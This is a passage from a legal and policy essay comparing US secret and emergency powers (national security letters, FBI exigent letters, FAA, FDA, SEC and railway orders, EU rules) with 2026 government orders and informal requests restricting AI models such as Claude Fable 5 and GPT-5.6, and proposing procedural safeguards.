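Fifteen days after reissuing that opinion, the Ninth Circuit decided *In re Three National Security Letters* (2022). A provider had received three letters in 2011 but took no action on their nondisclosure orders until 2018, when it asked the government to seek court review. The trial judge read the secret declarations and extended the orders with no end date. The provider didn't dispute that secrecy was still necessary, but argued that the judge had to schedule future reviews. The Ninth Circuit disagreed because the provider could restart the process at any time with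 a brief request.

That answer is fair to a company that wants to speak. But the records are about a customer, who has the strongest reason to object and doesn't know about the letter, while the company has little to gain by repeatedly asking to discuss them. EFF's *Proposed Rewrite of NSL Statutes* (2019), from the digital-rights group whose lawyers represented CREDO and Cloudflare, would limit the ban to 30 days after the company receives the letter. The FBI would then have to keep track of each case, which seems sensible, although with thousands of letters a year it would also mean much more paperwork. Courts have not moved in this direction. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit refused to let Twitter publish exact figures for the national security demands it had received in the second half of 2013.

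### What the auditors found

Congress ordered the Justice Department's Inspector General, an internal watchdog, to audit the letters. His March 2007 report covered 2003 to 2005, when the FBI recorded 143,074 requests. His staff examined 293 letters in 77 investigative files at four field offices. In 17 of the files, or 22 percent, they found at least one possible violation that the FBI had not reported. The files also contained more letters than the FBI's database, so the totals the FBI had given Congress were too low. In most cases the FBI could have obtained the same information by following the rules.

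The second report, in March 2008, covered a random sample of 375 letters issued in 2006, after Congress began requiring a certificate of harm. The FBI still attached nondisclosure orders to 97 percent of them. The Inspector General also rechecked files that FBI reviewers had examined in three field offices, and found about three times as many violations as the reviewers had.

The worst abuses involved requests that weren't national security letters. Employees of telephone companies worked inside an FBI headquarters unit, where agents could ask them for records directly. Agents gave them "exigent letters", in which they claimed an emergency and promised that formal legal papers would follow. The first report counted at least 739 of these letters, covering about 3,000 telephone numbers, and found that many concerned no emergency. A third report, the Justice Department Office of the Inspector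 General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Use of Exigent Letters* (2010), found that the letters' claim that the FBI had already submitted subpoenas to federal prosecutors was usually untrue. It also reports that the agent who signed the first letter, in November 2002, called them "placeholders".

Agents also asked for records by email, by telephone and on sticky notes. They obtained the call records of reporters at the Washington Post and the New York Times without the Attorney General's approval, which the department's rules required. In 2006 the FBI issued 11 "blanket" letters to give legal cover to earlier requests, and these letters also broke the rules. Joseph Billy, a senior counterterrorism official, told the Inspector General that "there was never a timeout period" for a compliance check. In April 2007 he still didn't know about one of the improper methods his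 division had used.

At an April 2010 hearing of a House Judiciary Committee panel, its chairman, Jerrold Nadler, said the report detailed hundreds of violations of law and internal rules. The FBI's general counsel, Valerie Caproni, described the use of exigent letters as the practice of one headquarters unit between 2003 and 2006 (*FBI's use of Exigent Letters*, 2010). The FBI banned exigent letters in 2007 and later introduced a computer system that makes agents complete the required steps before issuing a national security letter.

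Her description fairly limits the scope of the scandal, but it also shows how long one office could go on this way. The telephone companies had little reason to complain, and their customers didn't know. Congress received reports, but they were based on the FBI's incomplete records. The problem came to light because Congress sent in someone who had access to the files and no stake in the investigations. The same risk arises when an official imposes an emergency restriction and promises the paperwork later, unless someone outside the office checks that the paperwork arrives.

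The FBI still uses national security letters a good deal. ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), from the office that oversees US intelligence agencies, shows that the FBI issued between 8,865 and 11,158 letters a year from 2023 to 2025. One letter can contain several requests, and the FBI made 29,203 of them in 2025. That is roughly 40 percent below the yearly average for 2003 to 2005, even on the FBI's incomplete count for those years. The Justice Department (2026) divides the 2025 total this way:

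| Type of request | Requests | People concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Records about US persons | 7,519 | 1,962 |
| Records about other people | 14,004 | 3,819 |
| Subscriber details only | 7,680 | 1,690 |

A US person can be a citizen, a permanent resident or an organisation. The FBI may count someone twice if agents spelled the name differently, so the letters probably concerned fewer than 7,500 people.

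### A secret order and an unpublished one

The best argument for hiding an order itself, as well as the reasons for it, is that disclosing it can reveal the investigation. If an internet provider with 200 customers announces that the FBI has asked about one of them, a spy among the 200 will probably change accounts and warn his contacts. Secrecy also benefits an innocent customer, because neighbours and employers may draw conclusions before the investigation ends. Both reasons apply whether the FBI's evidence is strong or weak.

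The public can tolerate this secrecy partly because the FBI can use a letter to get records without interrupting the service. The person whose records the FBI takes loses some privacy without a chance to object, which is a serious harm, but other customers notice no change and have no decisions to make. When Commerce cut off Claude Fable 5, users needed to know whether to expect it back and whether to trust what it had already produced. Secrecy could have hidden the cause of the shutdown but not the shutdown itself, and users might have assumed a technical failure or a security breach.

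A nondisclosure order makes more sense for a narrower measure. Suppose the FBI finds that a foreign intelligence service is using a dozen accounts, and wants the developer to quietly limit what the model does for them while agents trace the operators. An announcement would end the investigation, and ordinary users would lose nothing from the secrecy. But Section 2709 wouldn't be enough, because it lets the FBI collect records but not require changes to a service.

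The June order was secret in a weaker sense, since the published accounts mention no ban on discussing it. Nvidia was likewise free to tell its investors about its chip letters. When an order like this is unpublished, the company decides whether the public finds out, usually with its own interests in mind. A developer that wants public support will speak up, while one hoping for a licence may prefer not to annoy the officials who grant it. A company that does speak can leave out embarrassing details, and officials may say little in reply because export law restricts what they can reveal about licensing.

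An unpublished export letter leaves the company freer to speak than a nondisclosure order does, but in some ways the government has less to justify. No official has to certify that publication would cause harm, and nobody has to reconsider the secrecy after three years. The government reports every year how many national security letters the FBI issues, but Commerce doesn't seem to publish a count of its is-informed letters.

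A developer that receives an emergency restriction should check whether the order forbids disclosure or an official has only asked for discretion. If the order forbids disclosure, the developer should ask which statute allows the ban and state in writing that it wants a judge to review it. The Ninth Circuit upheld the FBI's nondisclosure orders because the law limits when officials can impose them and makes the government defend them in court. A ban that an official just added to an export letter would have neither safeguard, and a court would probably refuse to enforce it.

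## Asking instead of ordering

A statute authorizes the FBI's secret letters, but an official needs no statute or order to ask a company to hold a model back. A request leaves no document to challenge, no administrative record and usually no written reason. A court will probably refuse to hear a complaint, because the APA lets people sue over final agency action, roughly a decision with legal consequences, and a company that turns down a request has broken no law. American officials seem to have preferred this method since the June order against Anthropic.

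### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was ready to launch its GPT-5.6 models in late June, while Claude Fable 5 was still offline. Two White House offices, one for cyber policy and one for science and technology, asked the company to release them first to a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. The Information reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told his staff that agreeing was the best way to get the models widely released soon.

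The preview began on 26 June with around 20 companies. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI's announcement that it was acting at the government's request, with partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". According to Quartz (2026), Altman went further in a memo to employees, describing officials approving access one customer at a time. Sharing a customer list with officials leaves the choice of customers to the company, whereas waiting for their approval does not. The request was never published, so outsiders had to choose between OpenAI's two versions of it.

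OpenAI disliked the approval process but expected it to be temporary, according to a person familiar with its thinking cited in *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. This proved correct when the administration cleared a broad launch on 7 July, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. The models went on general release two days later, 13 days after the preview began.

This was a gentler measure than the June order. No user lost a product, about 20 companies could start work at once, and OpenAI avoided an official finding that its model was dangerous. But Anthropic's lawyers had two legal provisions to read on the first evening, while OpenAI's lawyers had none, as far as the published accounts show. Officials also did not announce what they would test during those 13 days or what result would have held the model back.

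### The voluntary framework

President Trump's executive order of 2 June was supposed to replace this kind of improvisation with a routine. It gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities and a scheme for giving the government early access to models. A developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model", and the director of the NSA decides using the classified test. If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with outside partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners.

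The order rules out a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" scheme. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) quotes part of this clause. The law firm WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* concludes that developers keep control of their launch dates and the government has no veto.

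Formally, a developer can decline the test, but one that takes part has little basis for contesting the result. As the law firm Wilson Sonsini explains in WSGR Data Advisor, the order doesn't define advanced cyber capabilities, sets no deadline for the NSA's answer, and provides for developers to receive their results only "as appropriate". The firm also points out that a covered model is a strong candidate for export controls. A developer that volunteers may therefore be helping the government justify an order against it.

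The whole delay can also run longer than the 30 days because public release usually comes after the partner phase, according to Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. It is unclear what happens if the time runs out while the two sides still disagree. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes that a developer could apparently release its model anyway, but might face legal and financial backlash.

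The White House announced on 3 August that its AI framework was final, but would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using them (Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The framework left out open-weight models. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that a left-right coalition wanted the framework published and that open-source developers had mostly been left out of the preview. Large companies had read rules that their smaller competitors had not seen. The text was still secret in mid-October, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed which models it covered as one of the open questions.

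*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), an Axios article of 6 December, gives the most informative account of how review works in practice. VandeHei writes that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows and occasionally slows them, "like a secret regulatory regime", and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He names none of them and doesn't say whether officials acted under the August framework. If he is right, practice goes beyond the order, which gives nobody the power to reject a model. The companies may have agreed to every delay, but outsiders can't tell.

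Some of this secrecy is justified, since a developer that knew the test questions could train a model to fail them. That doesn't justify hiding the procedure, such as how long a review can last and whether a developer can contest the result. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA director both set the standard and apply it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. Both of its proposals could be carried out without revealing test questions. Research centres already under contract to the Defense Department would check the assessments, and a civilian standards agency would publish criteria for choosing trusted partners.

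### The pause in cryptography research

The framework covers models approaching release, but the NSA's most far-reaching request concerned research inside the companies. According to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the government that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work, and the administration asked the companies to pause.

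The talks began in the summer and stayed secret for months. The New York Times reported the request on 3 December. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the newspaper's account, which says the NSA also wanted the companies to confine further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. VandeHei was unsure whether every company had complied. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Geo News, cites two unnamed sources who said that all three had paused their research, Anthropic since October and Google since November.

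On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI that did not mention a pause. The companies wrote that they had promptly reported weaknesses in widely used cryptography, consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when, and restricted access to the findings. They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The statement reads like a polite objection to a request the companies preferred not to mention. But in a podcast broadcast the next day, Altman said the government had "correctly" decided that such choices were its to make, so OpenAI, at least, doesn't seem to want a dispute with the government.

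Secrecy is better justified here than it was in June, because rival researchers who learn that an attack exists know where to look. The government also used the pause to prepare a public warning, which the NSA issued on 2 December. But one of the Reuters sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters there was "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". The NSA may have a convincing answer to this, but a request doesn't require it to give one.

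The NSA has since sent the companies proposed rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, give the agency a first look at significant findings, and limit commercial users' ability to find weaknesses. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements or which agency would enforce them. Whether the rules are formal matters most to foreign staff, some of whom could be shut out of their own work if the government classified it, according to one source. A formal rule would need a statute that allows this, and the staff could then dispute the statute.

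### When a request becomes a threat

The Constitution limits government requests mainly through the First Amendment. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court considered a Rhode Island commission that sent book distributors lists of publications it found objectionable for young people. The commission could not ban anything, but its notices thanked distributors in advance for cooperating and mentioned its duty to recommend obscenity prosecutions. A police officer usually called soon afterwards to ask what the distributor had done. One wholesaler received at least 35 notices and sent the books back. The Court held that this was censorship, objecting that the commission gave no notice or hearing before listing a book and that no judge supervised the process. A request to an AI company lacks the same safeguards.

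The modern test comes from *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). The association alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, had told insurers she would go easier on their unrelated violations if they stopped doing business with gun groups. The Court ruled unanimously that officials may argue and criticise as forcefully as they like but may not coerce a private company into punishing or suppressing someone's speech for them. Lower courts look at four things:

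- the official's wording and tone;
- whether the official has regulatory power over the company;
- whether the company took the message as a threat;
- whether the official mentioned consequences.

The GPT-5.6 request would be hard to condemn on those factors. Nobody has published its wording or reported an explicit threat, and OpenAI calls its cooperation voluntary. The White House offices that made the request don't issue licences or fines, though Lutnick had shown two weeks earlier what another part of the government could do. Officials were worried about the model's hacking ability, not its opinions, and no court has settled whether limiting access to a model for that reason suppresses speech.

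The cryptography request raises a stronger free-speech concern, because a mathematical paper is plainly speech. In the 1990s the government required licenses to export encryption software, and a Ninth Circuit panel ruled in 1999 that a mathematician's source code was protected expression. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before the courts settled the question. A researcher with evidence that the NSA pressured them not to publish would have a real First Amendment argument.

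### Who could sue

A company that gives in to pressure has the least reason to sue, even though it has the best claim, because it will need the same officials' goodwill for its next model. That leaves its customers and other researchers to bring the case. In *Bantam Books*, the publishers sued over notices sent to their wholesaler. The Court allowed the suit partly because a wholesaler who loses a few titles has little reason to go to court.

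*Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) made such suits much harder. Two states and five social media users claimed that federal officials had pressured platforms into removing posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Court held, six to three, that they lacked standing, the personal stake a plaintiff needs to sue. The platforms had their own reasons for removing posts and had begun doing so before officials contacted them, so the plaintiffs could not tie particular removals to the government. They also had to show a substantial risk of new harm from official pressure in the near future.

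A customer refused early access to GPT-5.6 could have met the first difficulty by quoting OpenAI's statement that it was acting at the government's request. The second would probably have defeated the claim, because the restriction ended in 13 days. An outside cryptographer whom a chatbot now refuses to help faces a continuing restriction, but the companies present their new safeguards as their own decision. The cryptographer would have to prove that the companies would have acted differently without the NSA.

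Suing for damages is no more promising. After the NRA won in the Supreme Court, the appeals court held in 2025 that Vullo had immunity because earlier cases had not clearly established that her conduct was unlawful.

### Why officials will keep asking, and what they should write down

Requests have some advantages over orders. Officials can make one before a model is public, when a delay does the least harm, and expand access customer by customer as they learn more. According to an essay in Just Security, tests of whether an AI model causes harm are still contested and underdeveloped, so a binding standard might be wrong within months. A company may sincerely prefer a quiet two-week delay to a formal finding that its customers and competitors can read. If the alternative to the GPT-5.6 request was another worldwide shutdown, OpenAI's users were better off with the request.

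Each safeguard that courts and Congress attach to formal orders makes an order slower and riskier for the official, while a phone call remains as quick and safe as before. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic led to a lawsuit and twelve questions from members of Congress. OpenAI responded to the request it received by saying publicly that it was cooperating. This doesn't prove that officials changed method to avoid trouble, since GPT-5.6 was not yet public and there was nothing to recall. But officials still have an incentive to ask instead of order, and stricter rules for orders, however sensible, will strengthen it.

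Requiring a short record of every request would be a better way to remove the incentive than relaxing those rules. The record would state who made the request, what they asked for and when the request expires. The official could telephone first and send the record within two working days, the deadline that export regulations already set for written notice when the Commerce Department first gives notice by telephone.

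The name and office of the person asking would show whether that person has power over the company and whom a plaintiff could sue. The description of the request would separate what the government wanted from what the company chose to do, a distinction the plaintiffs in *Murthy* could not establish. With an end date, someone would have to decide whether to ask again. The published accounts of the cryptography pause mention no end date, and Anthropic's pause has already lasted about two months.

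The note need not contain reasons or evidence, so it would take minutes to write and reveal little. If even the request is sensitive, as the cryptography one was, officials could classify the note and send a copy to an inspector general and the congressional intelligence committees. The FBI's misuse of exigent letters shows why someone outside the office should check the paperwork. A note would not make a bad request good, and officials could still leave the threat unspoken, but a two-week favour would be much less likely to become a permanent restriction unnoticed.

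A company doesn't have to wait for Congress to require this. After the call, it can email the official its understanding of the request and when it expects the request to end, and ask for corrections. In June, OpenAI announced that the government had made a request and roughly what it had asked for, but didn't say which officials had made the request or when it would end.

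## Safety regulators that act first and hear soon after

Regulators of aircraft, railways, food and company shares can issue formal orders that take effect at once, though some officials may prefer a phone call because they expect an order with reasons and a hearing to take weeks. Congress set a limit in days on each of these powers, after which the regulator must hold a hearing, a judge must rule or the order ends, but an is-informed letter has no such limit.

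### Aviation: a ruling on the emergency within a week

Pilots and charter companies need a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Under section 44709 of title 49 of the U.S. Code, the FAA can suspend or revoke a certificate when safety requires it, but it must first tell the holder the charges or other reasons. In an emergency it can act before hearing the holder's answer, but it still has to give the reasons. The supply-chain law used against Anthropic lets an agency postpone both giving its reasons and hearing the answer.

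Regulators can also make these reasons public. On 27 February 2026 the FAA (2026) announced that it had revoked the certificate of StarFlite Aviation, a Houston charter company. The same day, it published its allegation that managers had falsified the training records of at least ten pilots by recording flight tests that never took place.

The holder can appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which also investigates crashes and has been independent of the Transportation Department since 1974. An export-control appeal, by contrast, would have gone to a subordinate of the official who signed the June order. In an ordinary case, an appeal to the NTSB suspends the FAA's order until the Board decides. In an emergency the order stays in force, and the statute and the Board's rules in the eCFR set a faster timetable:

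1. Within 2 days of receiving the order, the holder can ask the Board to rule that no emergency exists. A letter is enough, but it must include a copy of the order.
2. The FAA has 2 days to reply, and a judge rules within 5 days of the request.
3. Within 10 days of the order, the holder must appeal against the order itself.
4. The FAA then files a formal complaint within 3 days, and the holder answers within 5.
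5. The judge holds a hearing within 30 days of the appeal and announces a decision at the end of it.
6. Either side has 2 days to appeal to the full Board, which must decide within 60 days of the original appeal.

The NTSB's *How to file Emergency Appeals* explains that a hearing usually lasts a day or two. The Board can reject the FAA's findings of fact. Until 2012 it also had to accept the FAA's interpretation of the law unless the interpretation was arbitrary, but Congress removed that requirement.

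The first ruling, on whether there is an emergency, favours the FAA. The judge assumes that the FAA's allegations are true and asks whether suspending the order during the appeal would probably compromise safety. Congress added this step in 2000, and AVweb's *The "Hoover Dam"* reports that none of the 24 pilots and others who used it in the first six months won a suspension. AVweb also found that judges would accept that there was an emergency even when the FAA had been slow to act. For example, StarFlite's last alleged false entry was 15 months old when the FAA revoked its certificate.

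When the NTSB reviewed its rules in 2012, some commenters called the assumption fundamentally unfair. The rules now let both sides submit affidavits and records about the emergency, but few holders win. In 2025 the NTSB received 68 emergency appeals and nine petitions disputing the emergency, and it granted one of the petitions.

There isn't much sign that five days of review makes the FAA more careful about declaring emergencies. Emergencies made up nearly half of the Board's new cases in 2023 and about a quarter in 2024 and 2025.

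### Air Trek's eleven months

Air Trek, an air-ambulance company in Punta Gorda, Florida, was entitled to this timetable, but its case took much longer. The FAA grounded the company on 24 May 2008 with an emergency order suspending its certificate indefinitely. On 10 June, 17 days later, the agency replaced that order with an emergency revocation, so Air Trek had to start again.

A judge heard the case in October and reversed the revocation after finding only two violations related to flight operations, at a Virginia base that had since closed, according to AINonline's *NTSB judge reinstates Air Trek's certificate* (2008). The FAA appealed, but the full Board upheld the judge's narrower order on 22 April 2009, according to AviationPros' *NTSB Finds FAA's Revocation of Air Ambulance Operating Certificate “Short on Proof”* (2009). By then Air Trek had been grounded for 333 days.

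The case would have ended in August 2008 under the statutory timetable. A certificate holder can waive the fast deadlines, and Air Trek probably did so to prepare its defence, since a company accused of many violations may need more than 30 days to collect evidence. Under the NTSB's *General Standing Order Applicable to All Cases Before Tribunal* (2026), judges now give emergency cases priority even when the holder has waived the deadlines. An AI developer would face the same choice between an early hearing and a well-prepared one, and it would lose customers with each week of preparation.

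Other FAA cases have also taken a long time. The agency grounded Transair, a Hawaiian cargo airline, in 2021 and announced in May 2022 that it intended to revoke its certificate. FreightWaves' *Transair to resurrect Hawaii cargo business after defeating FAA shutdown* describes the judge's eventual decision against the FAA as damning. Companies that win before the Board can ask for legal fees but not lost revenue.

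### How often the FAA loses

The NTSB's annual reports count emergency cases and hearings but not results, so it is hard to say how often judges narrow or reverse an emergency order. They show that most emergency appeals never reach a hearing. The Board received 107 emergency cases in 2023 (*2023 Annual Report to Congress*) and 111 in 2024 (*2024 Annual Report to Congress*). With the 68 from 2025, that makes 286 in three years. Its judges held 48 hearings of every kind in that time, so at most about one emergency appeal in six got a hearing. Many of the others probably settled.

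The available figures on results are old and cover ordinary cases as well as emergencies. AVweb's *Reviewing NTSB Appeals in 2002* looked at 79 rulings by the full Board and found that the FAA had won 63 and certificate holders 15. Appeals against a judge's decision, by either side, succeeded only about a quarter of the time, so an early hearing is valuable if the company is ready for it.

### Orders that end by themselves

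The aviation timetable depends on the Board having judges at work. When federal funding lapsed on 1 October 2025, the Board sent all its judges home. NTSB's *Notice of Unavailability* (2025) told certificate holders that even emergency hearings would wait until funding returned. Section 44709 doesn't cancel an emergency order when the Board misses a deadline, so companies the FAA had grounded could not resume flying.

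Congress made a different choice for railways. The Transportation Secretary can order a railway to stop a dangerous practice at once, and the company can ask for a formal review. The U.S. Code's *Emergency authority* ends the order after 30 days if the review isn't finished, unless the Secretary decides in writing that the emergency still exists. The order must also describe the danger and explain how the company can get relief. As far as the press accounts show, Lutnick's letter to Anthropic did not explain what would lift the restriction.

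The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has a stricter limit. It can halt trading in a company's shares without warning if it thinks that the public interest and the protection of investors require this, but only for 10 business days. In the 1970s the limit was ten days, but the SEC extended its halts past that limit by issuing new orders. It halted trading in the shares of Canadian Javelin on 29 November 1973, apparently because of misleading press releases, and issued another order as each one expired, until 26 January 1975. A second series of orders ran from April 1975 until 2 May 1976, according to OpenJurist's *Sloan v. Securities and Exchange Commission*.

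Samuel Sloan, who owned 13 of the shares and had also bet on their price falling, challenged the SEC's orders halting trading. In *SEC v. Sloan* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the SEC could not extend a halt by issuing new orders based on the same circumstances. Congress had provided a separate procedure, with notice and a hearing, for longer suspensions. The Court decided the case even though the halts were over, because such short orders would otherwise escape review. The D.C. Circuit later did the same in *Ralls*.

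Justice Brennan wrote separately in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Securities & Exchange Commission v. Sloan* that the SEC's use of the power had been flagrantly abusive. Another opinion counted 37 orders, nearly all without emergency findings, but would have allowed occasional renewals in a real emergency. Ten days may be too short, for example, to warn investors about a suspected manipulation.

Congress has since adopted a limited version of that idea for emergencies affecting the whole market. The SEC can extend those orders beyond 10 business days if it finds that the emergency continues, but not beyond 30 calendar days. Even a short halt can do lasting damage, because brokers generally have to file paperwork before they can quote a small company's shares again, and some of these shares never regain an active market.

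### Food: a hearing within two business days

A factory that makes food for the American market must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Under section 350d of title 21, the FDA can suspend the registration if food from the factory has a reasonable probability of causing serious illness or death. The factory then cannot sell its food in the United States. Only the FDA's Commissioner can sign the order, so the agency's head is personally responsible for it.

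The FDA must offer the company an informal hearing within two business days of the suspension order, unless they agree on another date. The company can argue that the suspension is unjustified and discuss what it must do to reopen. If the FDA finds the grounds inadequate, it must restore the registration. Otherwise the company submits a plan to correct the problem, which the agency normally reviews within 14 days.

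The FDA's general hearing rule, reproduced by CustomsMobile, is more relaxed than the food statute. It gives the agency at least two working days after it receives a hearing request, while the food statute counts from the order itself. The U.S. Code's *Notification, nondistribution, and recall of controlled substances* sets a longer period. The company gets a chance to consult the FDA before an order to stop distribution, and a hearing within 10 days after it.

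The FDA first suspended a food facility's registration in November 2012, after its inspectors found salmonella in the plant and products of Sunland, a New Mexico peanut-butter maker, during an outbreak. The agency has rarely used the power since, so there is too little evidence to say how often a hearing changes the result. A suspended company argues its case to the FDA itself, while a pilot waits longer for a hearing but gets an independent judge.

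### European product law and AI models

The European Union already applies its product-safety procedure to AI models. Article 18 of Regulation 2019/1020, which governs how national authorities police products on the market, requires every order to state the exact grounds for it. The authority must promptly tell the company about the order and how to challenge it. Before acting, it must give the company at least 10 working days to respond. If the matter is too urgent for that, it must hear the company as soon as possible after acting and promptly review its decision.

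Article 94 of the EU's AI Act extends these rights to companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as Claude or GPT. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the Act's rules for such models. Under Article 93 it can request that a company comply with the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company and make any promises the company offers legally binding.

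Article 93 of the EU AI Act uses the word "request", but a company that ignores one can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A European request also comes with a legal basis, stated grounds and a right to reply, unlike American officials' requests to OpenAI and Anthropic.

The European rules have weaknesses too. The Commission can request measures that reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. Article 93 doesn't repeat that condition for a withdrawal, which needs only to be necessary and appropriate. The EU's general proportionality principle would probably fill the gap, but the powers are four months old and the courts have had little time to consider them. Article 18 also sets no fixed deadline for the later hearing.

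The June order gives a rough idea of how much the various deadlines would matter. Anthropic received it on the evening of Friday 12 June, and Lutnick withdrew it 18 days later, on 30 June.

| Regime | First review | If time runs out | The June order on the same clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Ruling on the emergency within 5 days of a petition | The order stays in force | Ruling by 19 June, final decision by 13 August |
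| Food | Hearing within 2 business days | The suspension stays in force | Hearing by 16 June |
| Securities | None required by the statute | The halt ends after 10 business days | Ends on 29 June |
| Railways | Formal review on request | The order lapses after 30 days unless renewed in writing | Lapses on 12 July |
| EU products | Hearing as soon as possible | The order stays in force | No fixed date |

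Anthropic's staff met Commerce officials on Monday 15 June, within the hearing deadline in the food rules, so a hearing that early would have been practical. A written statement of the facts would have made the meeting more useful, but Anthropic's staff did not have one. The time limit in the securities rules would have ended the order only a day sooner than Lutnick did, but Anthropic and its customers would have known the end date from the start.

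### Would these clocks work for AI?

FAA lawyers can usually compare conduct with a published rule, for example by checking whether a pilot took a required flight test. The FAA alleged that Transair had flown 33 flights with engine fan blades that fell short of the manufacturer's standards, and a judge could check that allegation against the standards. Commerce had no published standard for how much help with hacking a language model may give, so a judge with 30 days to rule could not easily have settled the dispute over how dangerous the Amazon bypass was.

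The first ruling in the aviation timetable would be easier to adapt, because it doesn't require the judge to decide whether the allegations are true. In June a judge could have assumed that the bypass did everything officials feared, and asked whether leaving Fable 5 online for a few weeks would probably cause serious harm. Evidence that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws would have been relevant. But the judge would have needed a written allegation, and Lutnick's letter contained no facts.

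Evidence about AI is also easier to reproduce in some ways than physical evidence. Nobody can take the same sample again once a factory has cleaned its equipment, but engineers can run the same prompts on a saved copy of a model and on its competitors. The answers may vary, so engineers need many runs, and even then they may not agree on how high a success rate is too dangerous.

A time limit can work even while experts disagree about how to test models. The SEC can halt trading on its own opinion of the public interest, which is about as vague as any standard proposed for AI, yet the halt ends after 10 business days. Until experts agree, an automatic end date seems a more reliable protection than a quick trial of the facts. The main risk is that the danger outlasts the order, since the government might, for example, need months to repair its own networks. The railway rule allows for this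 by letting the Secretary renew the order in writing, although the SEC's 37 orders suggest that officials can renew out of habit.

The ordinary aviation timetable is poorly suited to secret evidence, because NTSB rules generally bar either side from discussing the merits of a case privately with the judge. Congress wrote a separate procedure, in section 46111 of title 49, for certificate holders the government suspects of posing a terrorist threat. Under it, a judge can read classified evidence privately, and the government can give the holder an unclassified summary. A timetable for AI cases would need a similar procedure for the few that depend on secret intelligence, but a case like the Amazon bypass could follow the ordinary timetable.

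AI also has no equivalent of the NTSB. CAISI has the technical staff to judge a bypass quickly, but it is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the June order. Federal judges are independent of the department, but most would need an expert's help to understand the test results, and five days is little time to find one.

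## A procedure for emergency orders against AI systems

American officials who want to restrict an AI model immediately will usually choose between an export letter, a supply-chain exclusion and a phone call. Regulators of aircraft, food and railways can act just as fast, but they must give the company reasons, a quick hearing or an end date for the order.

| Instrument | Takes effect | Standard of proof | Who gets reasons, and when | Neutral reviewer | Expiry |
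|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is-informed letter | At once | "Unacceptable risk" of a forbidden use | The recipient, with the letter, but no facts required | A court, on very narrow grounds | None |
| Entity List | At once | "Specific and articulable facts" | The public, in a short notice | A court, on very narrow grounds | None |
| Supply-chain exclusion, section 3252 | Once the Secretary signs | Written finding that exclusion is necessary | Congress; no duty to tell the company | Federal trial court, unless the Secretary limits disclosure | None |
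| Supply-chain exclusion, section 4713 | After 30 days' notice, or at once if urgent | Written finding that exclusion is necessary | The company, before the exclusion or soon after | D.C. Circuit | None |
| Sanctions designation | At once | Evidence that fits the executive order's criteria | The public, usually in a press release; the company sees the unclassified file later | Federal court | None |
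| National security letter | On delivery | Certified relevance to an investigation | A judge, if the company objects | Federal judge, if the company objects | FBI reviews the secrecy after three years and at the close |
| Informal request | When the company agrees | None | Anyone the official chooses | None in practice | None |
| Emergency aviation order | At once | Safety requires it | The certificate holder, with the order | NTSB judge, within 5 days of a petition | None |
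| Food registration suspension | At once | "Reasonable probability" of serious illness or death | The factory, by a hearing within 2 business days | None outside the agency at first | None |
| Emergency railway order | At once | Dangerous practice | The railway, in the order | Formal review on request | 30 days, unless renewed in writing |
| EU measure against an AI model | After 10 working days, or at once if urgent | Serious, substantiated concern, for measures that reduce a risk | The company, with the order | EU courts | None |

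None of the methods officials used against AI developers in 2026 had an end date, and only the supply-chain exclusions were open to ordinary court review.

### Proposals for a statute

Two days before the June order, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared advanced AI models with airplanes and called for regulation modelled on the FAA. Under this proposal, a qualified third party would test the largest models for four risks: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release based on those tests, with protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. After the order, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) called for a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

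The framework that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay offers legislators several safeguards to choose from. One would require the agency to sue for any remedy. In an emergency, the agency could impose a restriction first, but it would expire after a set period unless a court upheld it. Another safeguard would stop the agency from acting on its own view of the risk. The agency could act only if a developer had not published its required reports, if the independent evaluator was unqualified or lacked time or access, or if the evaluation had found a significant risk of catastrophe.

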